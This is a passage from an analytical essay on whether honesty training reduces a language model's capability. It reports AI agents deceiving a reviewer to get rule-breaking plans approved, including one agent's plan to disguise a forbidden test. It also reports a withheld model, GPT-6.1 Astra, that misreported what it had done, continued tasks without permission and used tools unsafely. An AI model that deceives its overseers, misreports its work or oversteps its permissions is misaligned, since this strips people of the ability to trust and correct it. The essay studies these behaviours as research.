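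The agents were not always honest. They broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. One agent planned to imitate a forbidden test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of these eight attempts produced a method that ranked among the top three. But this is still a clear case of a capable planner working out what a reviewer will believe and using that to get a plan approved, even though its task was to make another model more honest.

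### What honesty training costs

Testing dxu's third premise requires measuring a model's ability before and after training against deception. Few such measurements exist, and none of the studies described here measured planning.

Chen and colleagues did measure three other abilities: general knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions, such as a required format. For each of the ten failures, they compared the original model with the best corrected one. Knowledge held steady or improved in eight cases and mathematics in seven, but instruction-following fell in all ten. It fell by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for deception and four other failures.

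Each of these drops was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 questions. The study's check for lost ability would have missed any loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But scores dropped in all ten cases, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times if the training had no effect and the cases were independent. Some of the cases share a starting model, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss still seems likely.

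The drop in instruction-following probably isn't specific to honesty training, since it was similar when the agents trained models to protect private information or to resist prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Brief training on any narrow subject can disturb what a model learned before. If deception were specially tied to instruction-following, we would expect removing it to reduce that ability more than removing the other failures did.

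The choice of method matters too, at least for a simpler form of honesty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studies models that lost the habit of admitting ignorance after fine-tuning for a specialized task. Several existing methods for restoring this honesty made the models worse at the task, and the more honesty they restored, the more task ability the models lost. The paper's own method restored honesty without reducing ability, so the loss came from the other methods and was avoidable. However, admitting ignorance requires much less of a model than giving up a useful lie.

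Developers can also try to avoid reducing the model's ability by leaving its main behaviour alone. OpenAI has trained models to write a separate confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this still adjusts the parameters the model works with, so it could in theory make the model less capable. The paper's alternative is to train an honest second personality in added parameters that stay switched off while the model does its task, so the training can neither harm the model's work nor make it honest.

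The customer-service study hints indirectly that a model's skill at deception and its tendency to deceive can change separately. Training a model with rewards based on deception made its lies more successful in ordinary conversations, where it had no incentive to lie, but did not make it lie more often when it had an incentive. The study also reports that training for honesty made models lie less under the incentive.

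A proper test of dxu's premise would need tasks like the planner's, where honest and dishonest plans both depend on predicting another person. Researchers would train the model against deception and then measure how good its honest plans were. If the honest report's chance of approval fell from 60% to 40%, the training would have damaged the understanding of the reviewer that both plans rely on. If it stayed at 60% while the misleading reports disappeared, the training would have removed the deception without damaging that understanding. School mathematics scores can't distinguish these outcomes, because arithmetic doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs.

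### A more capable and less honest model

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

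Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off". Jain gave the example of staying within the scope of a task versus avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a similar statement and adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

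This is close to the difficulty that Soares described. A habit of working round obstacles is useful when a file is missing, but harmful when the obstacle is the need for a person's permission. Still, the trade-off Jain described concerns persistence and permission. Neither report says that making the model truthful about its actions would have made it worse at completing tasks, and OpenAI gave no rates of deception that would let anyone check this.

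The model became more capable and less honest at the same time, which shows that honesty does not automatically improve with planning. Many things differ between two versions of a commercial model, so this isn't evidence enough to conclude that one change caused the other. According to Mint, OpenAI will now concentrate on the safety of later models, which it expects to be even more capable. If OpenAI trains one of them to report its actions truthfully, measuring how well that model completes long tasks before and after the training would provide better evidence about dxu's third premise than anything published so far.
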